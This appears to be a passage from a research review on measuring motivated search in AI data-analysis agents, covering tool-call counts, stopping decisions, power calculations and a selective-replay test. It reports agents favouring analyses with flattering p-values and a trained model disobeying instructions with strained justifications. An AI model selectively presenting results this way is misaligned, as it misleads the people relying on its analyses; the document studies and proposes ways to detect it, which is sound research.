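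Bertolazzi and colleagues ran 100 of these games with each of 12 models. The share of tests that fitted the current guess ranged from about a quarter to more than four-fifths, and models with a higher share generally solved fewer games. This relationship remained strong after accounting for other differences between models. For almost every model, the guess was narrower than the real category in more than half of the turns. This is good evidence that the models often chose uninformative tests in a game where testing outside the guess was usually best. The same habit would have helped them in a game where guesses tended to be too broad.

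Some failures had little to do with the choice of tests. In games they lost, models were more likely to consider rules about spelling, such as "every word begins with the letter 'a'". A model that keeps considering the wrong kind of rule can fail even if it tests each one properly.

Neither game gave the models a reason to prefer one rule to another. The models may have tried examples that fitted their guesses out of habit, as people often do, rather than to protect those guesses.

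### With and without a persona

Experiments based directly on research into human motivated reasoning have found clearer effects when the model has a persona. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* tested eight models with eight personas based on political and social characteristics. Models judged evidence on gun control more accurately when it suited their assigned politics. They were also up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than models without personas. Prompts intended to reduce the bias were largely ineffective.

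*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* examined ten models without personas, and none closely followed the human pattern. The researchers gave the models the same information and questions as the people in four political studies, then compared how the models' and people's average opinions varied across the experimental conditions. They measured the similarity with a correlation that is 1 when the two sets of averages are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation for any model in any study was 0.53, and most were below 0.3.

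This null result is limited because the models declined to answer too often for a fair comparison in 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study. The methods used to motivate people may also have had little effect on the models. Participants in one study were told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, but a model without a persona has no party affiliation to justify.

In both experiments, models judged information that researchers had already chosen. The models could not look for more, so the results don't show whether having or lacking a persona would change when an agent stops searching.

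## Does a count of tool calls measure effort?

A count of tool calls measures effort only roughly, because agents can do the same work in very different numbers of calls. They also often keep going for reasons unrelated to the result they have just seen. Counts are most useful for comparing a model with itself, using the same tools on the same data, as Yang did. Even then, a difference of a few calls could have several explanations.

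### One script or twenty commands

Suppose two AI agents analyse the tutoring data and find that test scores fell. Both then check whether the fall depends on the choice of analysis. Four possible outcomes and five ways of choosing the sample give 20 specifications. The first agent writes a script that fits all 20 and prints the results in a table, while the second fits them one at a time.

| | First agent | Second agent |
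|---|---|---|
| Specifications fitted | 20 | 20 |
| Further tool calls (N) | 1 | 20 |

If an agent wrote scripts after expected results but worked one model at a time after surprising ones, its measured search asymmetry would be 19 calls, even though it tested every result equally thoroughly.

The first agent gets all 20 results before it can react to any of them, whereas the second sees each result before deciding whether to continue, so it can stop as soon as the fall disappears. The number of calls can therefore indicate how many chances an agent had to stop at a convenient moment, even when it is a poor measure of work.

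Real agents differ as much as these imaginary ones. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, gave 27 models the same 191 tasks and the same tools. In one task, the model had to audit 32 receipts. Four of the models that completed it correctly worked as follows:

| Model | Tool calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 |
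| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 |

A round is one turn by the model, in which it can make several calls at once. Sol combined the receipts into four sheets so that it could read several together. Terra ran text-recognition software on each receipt separately, but it made all 32 of those calls in two rounds. Terra made more than three times as many calls as Sol but took fewer rounds, so which of them worked harder depends on whether effort is counted in calls or in rounds.

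### Calls that achieve nothing new

An agent might mistype a command, reopen a file it has already read or format a table for its report, and each of these adds one to the count. To separate such calls from useful ones, Liu and colleagues developed a measure called the effective interaction rate. Three experts independently solved each task, and the researchers combined their solutions into a map of the facts, rules and intermediate results that an agent might need, such as the total on a particular receipt. A program then gave each call one of four labels:

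- **Effective** calls were the first to establish something on the map, or prepared for a call that did.
- **Redundant** calls worked but established nothing new.
- **Repeat** calls used the same tool with the same settings as an earlier successful call.
- **Error** calls failed.

For each task that a model solved,

**effective interaction rate = effective calls / all calls**

On routine tasks, such as applying an expenses policy, the average rate ranged from 37% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 82% for GPT-6 Astra. On tasks that required the model to work out a strategy, it ranged from 22% to 61%, and 21 of the 27 models averaged below 50%.

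Removing obvious mistakes from the count would not solve the problem. On tasks that both models solved, MiMo-V2.6-Pro made 4.6 fewer calls than MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Redundant calls accounted for 82% of the difference, while repeats and errors together accounted for only 8%.

The effective interaction rate would itself be a misleading test of asymmetric search, because it does not count calls that confirm a known fact. Suppose an agent finds that a vaccine appears to cause cancer, then gets the same answer with a second method. The second calculation would count as redundant, although a careful analyst should make that kind of check. In the saliva experiment, a second strip would have counted as a repeat. An agent that double-checked unwelcome results would therefore appear less efficient after getting them, and the rate could not show whether its checks were sensible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge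 that their maps can leave out useful exploration.

More calls don't necessarily produce better work either. In *SceneActBench*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to arrange, build and animate three-dimensional scenes to match pictures or video frames. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 39 calls per run and scored 48.9 out of 100, while GPT-5.4, at medium reasoning, averaged 20 calls and scored 48.7. The highest scorer, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, averaged 11 calls. Across 11 model configurations, those that used more of their allowed steps tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.68).

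Extra steps can still help a given agent, even if the agents that take the most steps are not the best. When Zhao and colleagues scored the agents' work under step limits from 10 to 150, every configuration did better at the highest limit than at the lowest, by 12 to 28 points.

### The same abilities through different tools

The design of an agent's tools can change its count even when the tools let it do the same things. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested three models on 65 software problems, using six sets of tools with similar capabilities. Each model attempted each problem ten times with each set. In the basic set, the model typed commands into a shell, which is a text interface to the computer. In another, it wrote blocks of Python code instead. Success rates were similar, but the average number of steps was not:

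| Model | Shell | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 77 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 55 |

Most of this difference arose because the agents did more in each step. A single block of Python can search several files, change one and run a test. With Python, Qwen and Kimi took far fewer steps but received slightly more text from their tools in total. Claude did save some work, because in the shell it had often rewritten a whole file several times without running it. Xu and colleagues inspected 100 of the Python actions and found that the agents could have done 97 of them from the shell. The other three contained broken code whose purpose was unclear.

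A change of tools can affect models in opposite directions, so researchers can't correct for this by multiplying every count by the same number. When Xu and colleagues added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files, Qwen's runs became 33% shorter, but Kimi's became 5% longer and Claude's 8% longer. In the shell, Claude had combined about 1.5 operations in each command, and it tended to split them up when it had separate tools. Qwen had combined only 1.15, so it had fewer to split up, and its malformed commands fell from about one per run to one in every hundred runs with the new tools.

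A count of tool calls also depends on the software that runs the model. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 in their own system and in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same step limits. They warn that equal limits do not guarantee an equal number of actions, because the two systems package operations such as reading images and editing scenes differently.

We therefore can't conclude from Yang's counts that Gemini was more thorough than Claude, even though it ran far more commands. The asymmetries are also hard to compare between agents. If one agent needs three commands for a check that another does in one, the same extra check after a conflicting result will add three times as many commands to the first agent's count. But Yang gave each agent the same tools under every frame, so the tools alone can't explain why an agent ran more commands for vaccines than for alcohol.

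### Continuing a useless search

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found, with seven agents, that agents can continue a search they have already judged useless. A long search therefore may not mean that an agent is dissatisfied with what it has found.

Each question in their main experiment required the agent to combine facts from two paragraphs in a collection of ten. The agent could take up to eight actions, including its answer. The researchers sometimes made the search tool fail, so that it returned a paragraph from a different question's collection. In some runs the tool never worked, in others it recovered after one, two or three failures, and in others it worked at first and then broke, so neither giving up at once nor continuing to the end was always right.

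To find out what an agent thought of a result, Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation up to that point and asked the agent in the copy whether the last result was useful. The original agent never saw the question, so the question could not affect what it did next. Every model whose judgements they recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of the models did not call everything useless, since four of them recognised a needed paragraph as useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first found it.

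Yet most of the agents rarely acted on these judgements. After five useless results in a row from a tool that never worked, they chose to answer on very few questions:

| Model | Answered after five useless results |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 used all its actions on 282 of the 284 questions where this happened. When the researchers forced it to answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of them, so it often could have stopped there and answered correctly.

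Expecting another search to help may explain some of the agents' continued searching, but not all of it. Zhang and colleagues also asked three of the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443.

### Comparing decisions at the same step

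When a tool fails from the start, the number of useless results grows with the time passed, so it is hard to tell which one makes an agent stop. A test that compares how often the agent answers after one or two useless results with how often it answers after four or five can't separate these two explanations. In a simulation, an agent that always answered at the sixth action, whatever the evidence, scored 0.5 on this test, where zero should mean no response to the evidence.

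Zhang and colleagues therefore developed the time-matched contrast, which compares decisions at the same step after different histories:

**time-matched contrast = chance of answering if every result so far was useless − chance of answering if the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful**

The agent's own judgements determine which results count as useless. Suppose an agent has seen five results in each of 200 runs. In half of the runs, all five were useless. In the other half, the second was useful and the last three were useless. Different policies would produce different contrasts:

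- An agent that always answers at the sixth action will answer in all 200 runs, so the contrast is 1 − 1 = 0.
- An agent that waits for a deadline at the eighth action will answer in none of them, so the contrast is 0 − 0 = 0.
- An agent that answers after five useless results in a row will answer in all of the first hundred and none of the second, so the contrast is 1 − 0 = 1.
- An agent that answers only when it has found something useful will do so more often in the second hundred, so the contrast is negative.

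The researchers combined these comparisons for decisions made after three to six results. They left out the last action, because an agent must answer then or not at all. These were the contrasts under four conditions:

| Model | Basic prompt | Told the limit | Told when to stop | Forced to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
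| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

In the third condition, the agent had instructions to answer after five useless results in a row. In the fourth, the software running the agent enforced this rule by removing every option except answering. The positive contrasts there are unsurprising, but they show the pattern that results when an agent stops because of the evidence. Enforcing the rule raised the success rates of these four models and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 3 to 10 percentage points.

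The negative contrasts don't necessarily mean the agents behaved badly, since an agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues tried to allow for this by estimating the effect of each additional useless result separately from the effect of an earlier useful one. With the basic prompt, each additional useless result lowered the three smaller models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points. When the software enforced the rule, each one raised that chance by 15 to 17 points.

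The limit on actions had a much clearer effect. When the tool never worked and the three smaller models knew they had eight actions, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. When the researchers raised the limit to 16, the agents typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made roughly twice as many calls without getting more answers right.

An agent that always submits its report after 20 commands could appear to search asymmetrically when it does not. Suppose it first fits the key model at command 15 in its alcohol runs and at command 12 in its vaccine runs. It will then run five more commands for alcohol and eight for vaccines. That difference would come entirely from how quickly it reached the result, not from its reaction to the result.

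Most of the models in this experiment were small, and larger ones may stop more sensibly. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. The researchers had not saved most of its judgements, so they compared runs in which the tool failed from the start with runs in which it failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start (95% interval 5 to 18). This estimate comes from only 100 questions. Sonnet 5 also still used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

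The broken tool's results were also unusually easy to dismiss, because they came from other questions. When Zhang and colleagues used unhelpful paragraphs on the right topic instead, the models called them useless somewhat less often (84% to 97% of the time). After judging five of these results useless, the models stopped and answered on 2% to 23% of questions, so they still usually did not stop. The main results also held on 300 new questions.

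The experiment shows that an agent's decision to continue is weak evidence of what it thinks of the results so far. But it was about useless results rather than unwelcome ones, so it doesn't show that the asymmetries in Yang's data were illusory.

### Thinking between calls

Between tool calls, a model may also compare explanations, check its arithmetic or look for flaws in a result, and none of this adds to the count. One of Xu and colleagues' sets of tools included a scratchpad that only recorded the model's thoughts. The models mostly used it for what they would otherwise have written in their ordinary reasoning, so the same thought added to the count only when they had a scratchpad.

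A model can also think instead of calling a tool. When Zhang and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, it answered from memory on 97% of questions with a permanently broken tool, compared with 11% in its normal mode. Counting calls would have made the reasoning mode look like less effort. The extra thinking also didn't make the model better at deciding when to stop. When the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

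An alternative measure of effort is the length of the model's reasoning in tokens, the words and fragments of words that it reads and writes. Models tend to reason for longer on problems that people take longer to answer, so reasoning length is a natural counterpart to the time that the students in Edwards and Smith's study spent on each argument.

The resemblance doesn't extend to failed attempts. Researchers reported in June 2026 that these tend to be longer than successful ones in models but shorter in people. A person who can't solve a problem may give up or guess, while a model may keep trying ideas that don't work. A model's long reasoning after an unwelcome result could therefore indicate confusion rather than careful scrutiny. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, failed runs also took more calls and more rounds on average than successful ones for all 27 models, and about twice as many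 rounds for the typical model.

A model can also write pages of reasoning about an easy question, so length doesn't always reflect difficulty. One proposed alternative is to count only "deep-thinking tokens", for which the model's prediction keeps changing until late in its internal processing. This might exclude some padding, but outsiders usually can't inspect that processing in commercial models. The count also wouldn't show whether the model was thinking hard to find the truth or to find an excuse.

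Total tokens are easier to obtain but harder to interpret, because an agent usually rereads the whole conversation at every step. Suppose the task takes up 1,000 tokens and each step adds 500 more. The total amount of text that the agent reads is then

**10 steps: 10 × 1,000 + 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 32,500 tokens**

**20 steps: 20 × 1,000 + 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 115,000 tokens**

Doubling the number of steps multiplies the tokens by about 3.5, although the agent may have done only twice as much work. Liu and colleagues found that token use grew faster than the number of rounds for every model, and that the number of rounds predicted token use better than the number of calls did. An agent can also make more calls than another and use fewer tokens. On routine tasks, GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 18.6 calls and 224,000 tokens, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 14.7 calls and 331,000 tokens. Terra used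 fewer tokens because it made more of its calls in parallel.

### Long runs, limits and missing runs

A few very long runs can raise an average substantially, so the average may not show how a difference arose. If 49 runs each make two further calls and one makes 102, the average is four, although two is typical. The largest gap that Yang found for Claude, 3.4 commands, amounts to 170 extra commands over 50 runs. There might have been three or four extra commands in every run, or more than 40 in each of four runs and none in the rest. The first pattern would suggest a general habit, while the second might come from a few persistent software errors.

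Liu and colleagues show how much a few tasks can affect an average. Kimi-K3.1-Pro made 2.8 fewer calls on average than Kimi-K3 on 127 tasks that both models solved. When the researchers removed the 5% of tasks with the largest savings (about six), the difference shrank to 0.6. Removing the most favourable cases was bound to reduce the difference, but the same procedure left MiMo-V2.6-Pro with an advantage of 2.9 calls, down from 4.6.

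Step limits can make an asymmetry look smaller than it is. Suppose an agent would make four more calls after a confirming result and 12 more after a conflicting one, but it reaches each result at call 12 and must stop at call 20. It will make all four calls in the first case but only eight in the second, so the measured asymmetry will be four calls instead of eight. When a run ends at the limit, its count is only a minimum for the number of calls the agent would have made.

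A low enough limit on actions can hide a real response to evidence. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that stopped after seven useless results in a row. With a limit of eight actions, its time-matched contrast was zero, the same as for an agent that never stopped voluntarily. Limits are especially likely to matter for agents that use most of their allowed steps. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 used 83% of its steps on average, while GPT-5.4 on its medium setting used 33%.

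Leaving out runs that never reach the anchor can create an asymmetry by itself. Suppose an agent analyses the same data 50 times under each of two frames. In half of the runs it works carefully and makes eight further calls, and in the other half it works quickly and makes two, so the average is five under both frames. Now suppose that under one frame, 20 of the quick runs never fit the key model. The average for the remaining 30 will be

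**(25 × 8 + 5 × 2) / 30 = 7**

The agent now appears to make two more calls under that frame, although no run has become longer. Nearly all of Yang's medical runs seem to have reached the anchor, so this probably had little effect there. It could matter much more in an open-ended task, where many runs might never reach the anchor.

### Choosing a measure

For statistical work, the number of distinct specifications is probably the most informative single count. An agent that tries 20 specifications gets a count of 20 whether it runs them in one script or with 20 commands, and typing errors and exact repeats don't add to the total. The count also helps readers judge how likely the agent was to reach its preferred answer by chance. But researchers have to decide when two specifications are different enough to count separately, and the count misses many useful checks. For example, the analyst's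 search for coding errors in her tutoring data wouldn't raise the count unless she also fitted a new model.

Time and cost are easy to record, but both depend on things other than the agent's effort. An agent may wait ten minutes for slow software, and the same run may cost less after a company cuts its prices. Tool calls, time and cost measure different things, and none of them shows why the agent continued.

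| Measure | What it records | What it misses or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | How many times the agent acted | Misses thinking and the amount of work in each call; includes errors, repeats and formatting |
| Distinct specifications | How many different analyses the agent tried | Misses data checks, code review, reading and thinking; depends on what counts as different |
| Tokens | How much text the model read and wrote | Includes rereading, padding and confused reasoning; misses calculations done by software |
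| Time | How long the run lasted | Includes slow software and busy servers; misses work done in parallel |
| Cost | How much the run cost | Changes with prices and discounts; misses differences in how well the agent used the money |

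## What test would separate motivated search from reasonable double-checking?

The most convincing test would change which answer an agent is motivated to reach while keeping its expectations, data and task the same. If the agent then did extra work on whichever result had become unwelcome, neither surprise nor the subject matter could explain the extra work. The full design below is a proposal, though researchers have tried several of its parts in separate studies, often for other purposes.

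### Four explanations

Suppose an AI agent runs more checks when a vaccine appears to cause cancer than when alcohol does. It may be steering towards concluding that vaccines are safe, because of its training or instructions. It may find the result surprising and suspect a mistake. The word "vaccine" may make the task seem to need more work, whatever the result. Or the agent may have a mechanical habit, such as always submitting its report after 20 commands, and happen to reach the key result earlier in the vaccine runs, which leaves more commands for checks.

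More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they differ in what should happen to the extra work when a researcher changes one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Reverse the wish, keep the prior | Reverse the prior, keep the wish | Make the data more reliable, and say so | Reverse the result of the correct analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for one answer | Moves to the newly unwelcome result | Stays where it was | Continues | Moves to the other frame |
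| Surprise | Stays where it was | Moves to the newly surprising result | Shrinks | Moves to the other frame |
| Frame makes the task seem different | Stays with the frame | Stays with the frame | May change, but equally for both results | Stays with the frame |
| Mechanical habit | No change | No change | No change | No change, unless the agent reaches the result at a different step |

Yang has already tested the last column with the reversed datasets, and three of the four agents switched to running the extra commands in the other frame. We would expect that switch whether the agents wished for a particular result or were surprised by the one they got, so only the first two columns can reliably separate the two explanations.

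Varying the reliability of the data is a less decisive test than the table suggests. If one in a hundred of the chemists' instruments were faulty, instead of one in ten, the chance of a fault after a conflicting result would fall from 28% to about 3.5%, and a chemist would have much less reason to inspect hers. An agent that checked surprising results just as hard on carefully audited data would look suspicious, but it might be worried about mistakes in its own code or have ignored what the researchers said about the data. The test would also miss a wish that works exactly like a stronger prior, because the extra checking would shrink on reliable data just as reasonable checking does.

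### Changing what an agent wants

Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree a test of political bias must manipulate people's desires, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Outside politics, the factory game comes close, because chance decided which factory each player had invested in. It is less obvious how to give an AI agent a stake in the answer.

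One option is to assign each agent a persona, as Miao and colleagues did, but this may no longer work. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated their immigration experiment with three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported that immigration had a significant negative effect on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. A persona-based test could show no bias in these models only because the personas had no effect on them.

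A researcher could instead tell the agent that its client hopes the exposure is harmless, but the agent may treat the hope as evidence, which would change its prior along with its wish. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. The hints raised the log odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount, and they still had an effect when the prompt described the source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it. A client's hope could have a similar effect.

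Training gives researchers more control. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded one copy of a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, for recommending risky choices and another for recommending safe ones. They also trained one copy to favor immediate rewards and another to favor delayed ones. When they then instructed each copy to do the opposite of what it had learned, it increasingly disobeyed and gave strained justifications for doing so. To test search, researchers could reward one copy of an agent for concluding that an unnamed exposure is harmful and another for concluding that it is harmless, then give both the same new data.

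This training might also change what the copies believe, so researchers would have to measure each copy's prior again afterwards, by asking for probabilities as well as comparisons between claims. If one copy now thought the exposure was 80% likely to be harmful and the other thought it was 20% likely, a difference in search could come from either the wish or the prior. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* explains why even unlimited data on how the two copies responded to evidence might not show which one caused the difference.

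Changing the prior without changing the wish is probably easier. The prompt could state that 5% or 50% of similar exposures turned out to be harmful. A stronger method is to train a model on invented documents that present something as fact. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI used such documents to teach models the preferences of their graders and of other authorities, such as users or the law. Similar documents could describe an invented chemical as usually dangerous or usually safe. The chemical's name would stay the same, so the frame would not change. Researchers should again check that the model has learned the belief without also learning to favour one answer.

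Another test is to vary when agents learn what their client hopes to find. This is adapted from Little and Nunnari, who told some people which side to argue for before they read the evidence and others afterwards. Some agents would learn of the client's hope at the start, and others only after finishing their analysis, when it can't affect their search. If the two groups search differently, the hope has affected the search, though possibly by changing what the agents expect.

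### What to record besides the number of checks

A good check could have made the result look either stronger or weaker. In the tutoring example, searching every school's records for errors is a good check because the errors could lie in either direction, whereas dropping the school whose scores fell most can only raise the average. Researchers could run each check on many simulated datasets and record how often it moved the estimate up or down. A check that nearly always moves the estimate towards the wanted answer deserves a closer look, but it isn't necessarily wrong, because a proper correction for a known distortion can also have a predictable direction. Whoever judges whether a check was sensible should therefore see the method but not the result, as in blind analysis.

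Researchers should also record when an agent changes its specification and what it does next. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) examines how people choose between competing explanations of the same information. Someone who wants a particular conclusion may switch to an explanation under which the information supports it. For an AI agent, researchers can compare how often it stops after switches in each direction. Suppose an agent stops immediately after 60% of the changes that turn an unwelcome result into a welcome one, but after only 20% of the changes in the other direction. It looks like the agent is searching until it gets the result it wants, but an unbiased agent with a strong prior for that result could behave the same way. This pattern is good evidence of motivated search only if it reverses when the agent wants the opposite result.

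A reader also needs to know whether the agent runs the same check on welcome results. A trace contains only what the agent did, so they can easily miss a check it didn't run. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, showed 48 people analyses produced by an AI agent. When asked what they would try next, the participants rarely suggested specific alternatives to the agent's choices. They relied less on extreme results when they could see several possible analyses instead of one.

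Researchers could avoid this problem by listing the reasonable checks before the experiment and marking which ones each run left out. They could also run the missing checks themselves, since an agent's checks are usually code. In the tutoring example, they would take the second analyst's rule for dropping schools with patchy attendance records and apply it to the first analyst's town. If the first analyst's four-point gain then disappeared, the uneven checking would have affected his conclusion. If the gain remained, his conclusion would have been right despite his careless checking.

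### Modelling the decision to stop

Instead of counting steps after an anchor, researchers can model the agent's decision at every step. After each tool call, the agent either continues or submits its report. The proposed model estimates the odds that it stops at step t, given that it has not stopped already:

**log odds of stopping = step effect + frame effect + dataset effect + a × unwelcome + b × surprising**

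The last two variables describe the latest result. "Unwelcome" is 1 if the result goes against the wish, and "surprising" is 1 if it goes against the prior; otherwise each is 0. A negative a means that unwelcome results make the agent less likely to stop, and a negative b means the same for surprising results. The model can estimate a and b separately only if some results are unwelcome but expected and others are welcome but surprising, so the experiment has to vary the wish and the prior independently.

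Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of stopping at each step when the latest result is welcome and a 20% chance when it is unwelcome. If nothing else changes, then

**a = log(0.20 / 0.80) − log(0.40 / 0.60) ≈ −0.98**

If the result stays the same, the agent will take an average of 2.5 steps to finish in the first case (1 / 0.40) and 5 in the second (1 / 0.20), counting the step when it submits its report.

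The step effect controls for agents' tendency to stop after a certain number of calls, as the time-matched contrast does by comparing decisions at the same step. The frame effect controls for agents always taking longer on vaccines, and the dataset effect controls for files that are messy under any label. Runs that hit a limit can still be included, because the agent decided to continue at each step before the limit. Runs in which the agent never fits the key specification can also be included if the model has "no result yet" as another possible state.

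One weakness is that agents partly choose their own results. A careful agent may fit many specifications and so see more unwelcome results, and it may also be slow to stop for reasons unrelated to those results. In the model, this carefulness could look like a reaction to bad news. Researchers can guard against this by randomizing which answer the correct analysis gives, then comparing the resulting groups with every run included. Before seeing the traces, they also need to choose a rule for which result counts as the latest when one script prints 20.

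### How many runs would this take?

*The Fake News Effect* (2020) identifies low statistical power as a major obstacle to distinguishing motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating in people. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect. AI agents are easier to test in large numbers, but their behavior can vary widely between runs.

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of two tool calls between two groups. They assume a standard deviation of four calls and want 80% power with the usual 5% significance threshold. The standard formula gives

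**runs per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 / 2)² ≈ 63**

Here 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power.

A reversed experiment needs more runs because it compares two differences. Suppose an agent that wants the exposure to be harmless makes one more call after a harmful result than after a harmless one, and an agent that wants it to be harmful makes one fewer. The two differences, +1 and −1, are two calls apart. Estimating that gap takes four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance and raises the requirement to about 126 runs in each of the four cells, or 504 in total.

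Adding a second prior would create eight cells, but the experiment could still use the same 504 runs, with 63 per cell. Those runs could measure how the wish and the prior each change the agent's reaction to the result, because every run contributes to both comparisons.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. If researchers run an agent five times on each dataset, and the results for the same dataset have a correlation of 0.3, each run provides less new information:

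**multiplier = 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2**

The simple difference then requires roughly 140 runs per group, and the difference of differences roughly 280 per cell. With five runs on each dataset, that means 28 datasets for the first and 56 for the second.

This multiplier is right if every cell has its own datasets. Using the same datasets under both wishes can lower it, because a file that takes longer under both will not affect the difference. If all the correlation came from such files, the multiplier would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and 88 runs per cell would be enough for the difference of differences.

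Yang had about 50 runs behind each average and used the same datasets under every frame. With a standard deviation of four commands, the smallest difference of differences that design could detect with 80% power would be between 2.7 and 4.7 commands, depending on how much of the correlation cancelled out. Claude's difference of differences was 3.5, which falls within that range. A pilot study should therefore come first, to estimate how much the runs vary and check whether a few very long ones dominate the average.

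### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues have developed a test that doesn't depend on counting steps at all. Their method, selective replay, measures whether an agent is more likely to choose an analysis when its result looks favourable. It works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, with its code and a p-value.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's code on each of them.
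3. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as small as the original, and unfavourable ones, where it is larger.
4. They start the agent afresh on subsamples of both kinds, with the original prompt and no memory of its earlier work.
5. Each new run commits to an analysis, then sees a description of the original one and reports whether the two match.
6. The researchers compare how often the agent chose the original analysis on the two kinds of subsample.

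In one application, they asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare, on behalf of a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank. The agent tried six measures of support and chose one about government responsibility for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123).

The researchers then replayed the agent 1,000 times on data from 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). From these shares, they calculated a selection multiplier, which compares the chance of choosing the analysis when it looks favourable with the chance of choosing it overall:

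**multiplier = 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 2.42**

The weights in the denominator are the chances of getting favourable and unfavourable data if there were no real effect. Multiplying the original p-value by 2.42 gives a corrected value of about 0.03, so the result is still significant. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often in both kinds of subsample, the multiplier would have been 1.

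In a second application, to a well-known minimum-wage study, the same model chose its original analysis in 12.6% of favourable replays and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043. An agent may pass on one task and fail on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed almost no selection on these data and explicitly refused to lead with the smallest p-value, but in the researchers' simulations with no real effects, 74% of its reports were significant.

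In the same simulations, the replay test reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of significant findings from 98% to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. But the replay test also had less power. When the researchers added a real effect, the replay test detected it 49.5% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

### What selective replay assumes

The method requires data on independent units, such as people or countries, so that a random subsample resembles a smaller new dataset. The prompt can't depend on the data, and the p-value must be valid when the analysis is chosen in advance. The agent's code must do what the agent claims, and the agent must describe its analysis accurately and recognise a match. Gunsilius and colleagues call these last three requirements "trust your agent". They are demanding if the agent may be rationalising, although a separate model can check the matches, as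 GPT-6.1-Sol did in the minimum-wage study.

The method makes two further assumptions about the agent's behavior. The agent's tendency to favor good-looking results must not be weaker in the subsamples than in the full dataset, or the correction will be too small. The agent must also choose the original analysis often enough for that frequency to be measured. In the simulations, 19 of 99 original analyses never reappeared in any replay, even with 640 replays each. Replays also take a lot of compute, and the minimum-wage application used 3,000 of them.

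Selective replay detects choices that depend on the result, but it doesn't reveal a motive, because the selection may not be deliberate. In the immigration example, the agent reported a negative effect even though its client favoured immigration. When the researchers ran it again on the full data, it led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 runs for the pro-immigration client and 11 of 20 for an anti-immigration one. It seems to have selected a clear result regardless of which side it helped.

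A version aimed at motivated search could sort the subsamples by which answer the analysis supports, instead of by p-value. Researchers would then repeat the replays with the wish reversed and the prior unchanged. If the agent kept analyses that gave the wanted answer and dropped those that didn't, and this pattern reversed when the wish did, surprise would no longer be a good explanation. The original method's statistical guarantees would not automatically apply to this proposed extension. The extension would examine only the analysis the agent finally chose, so researchers would still need the stopping model to study how long the agent searched.

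### Trying the test on known cases

Researchers should try any of these measures on models they have trained to be motivated reasoners before using it on an ordinary agent. If a measure fails to detect motivated reasoning in those models, it is unfit for finding cases that researchers don't already know about.

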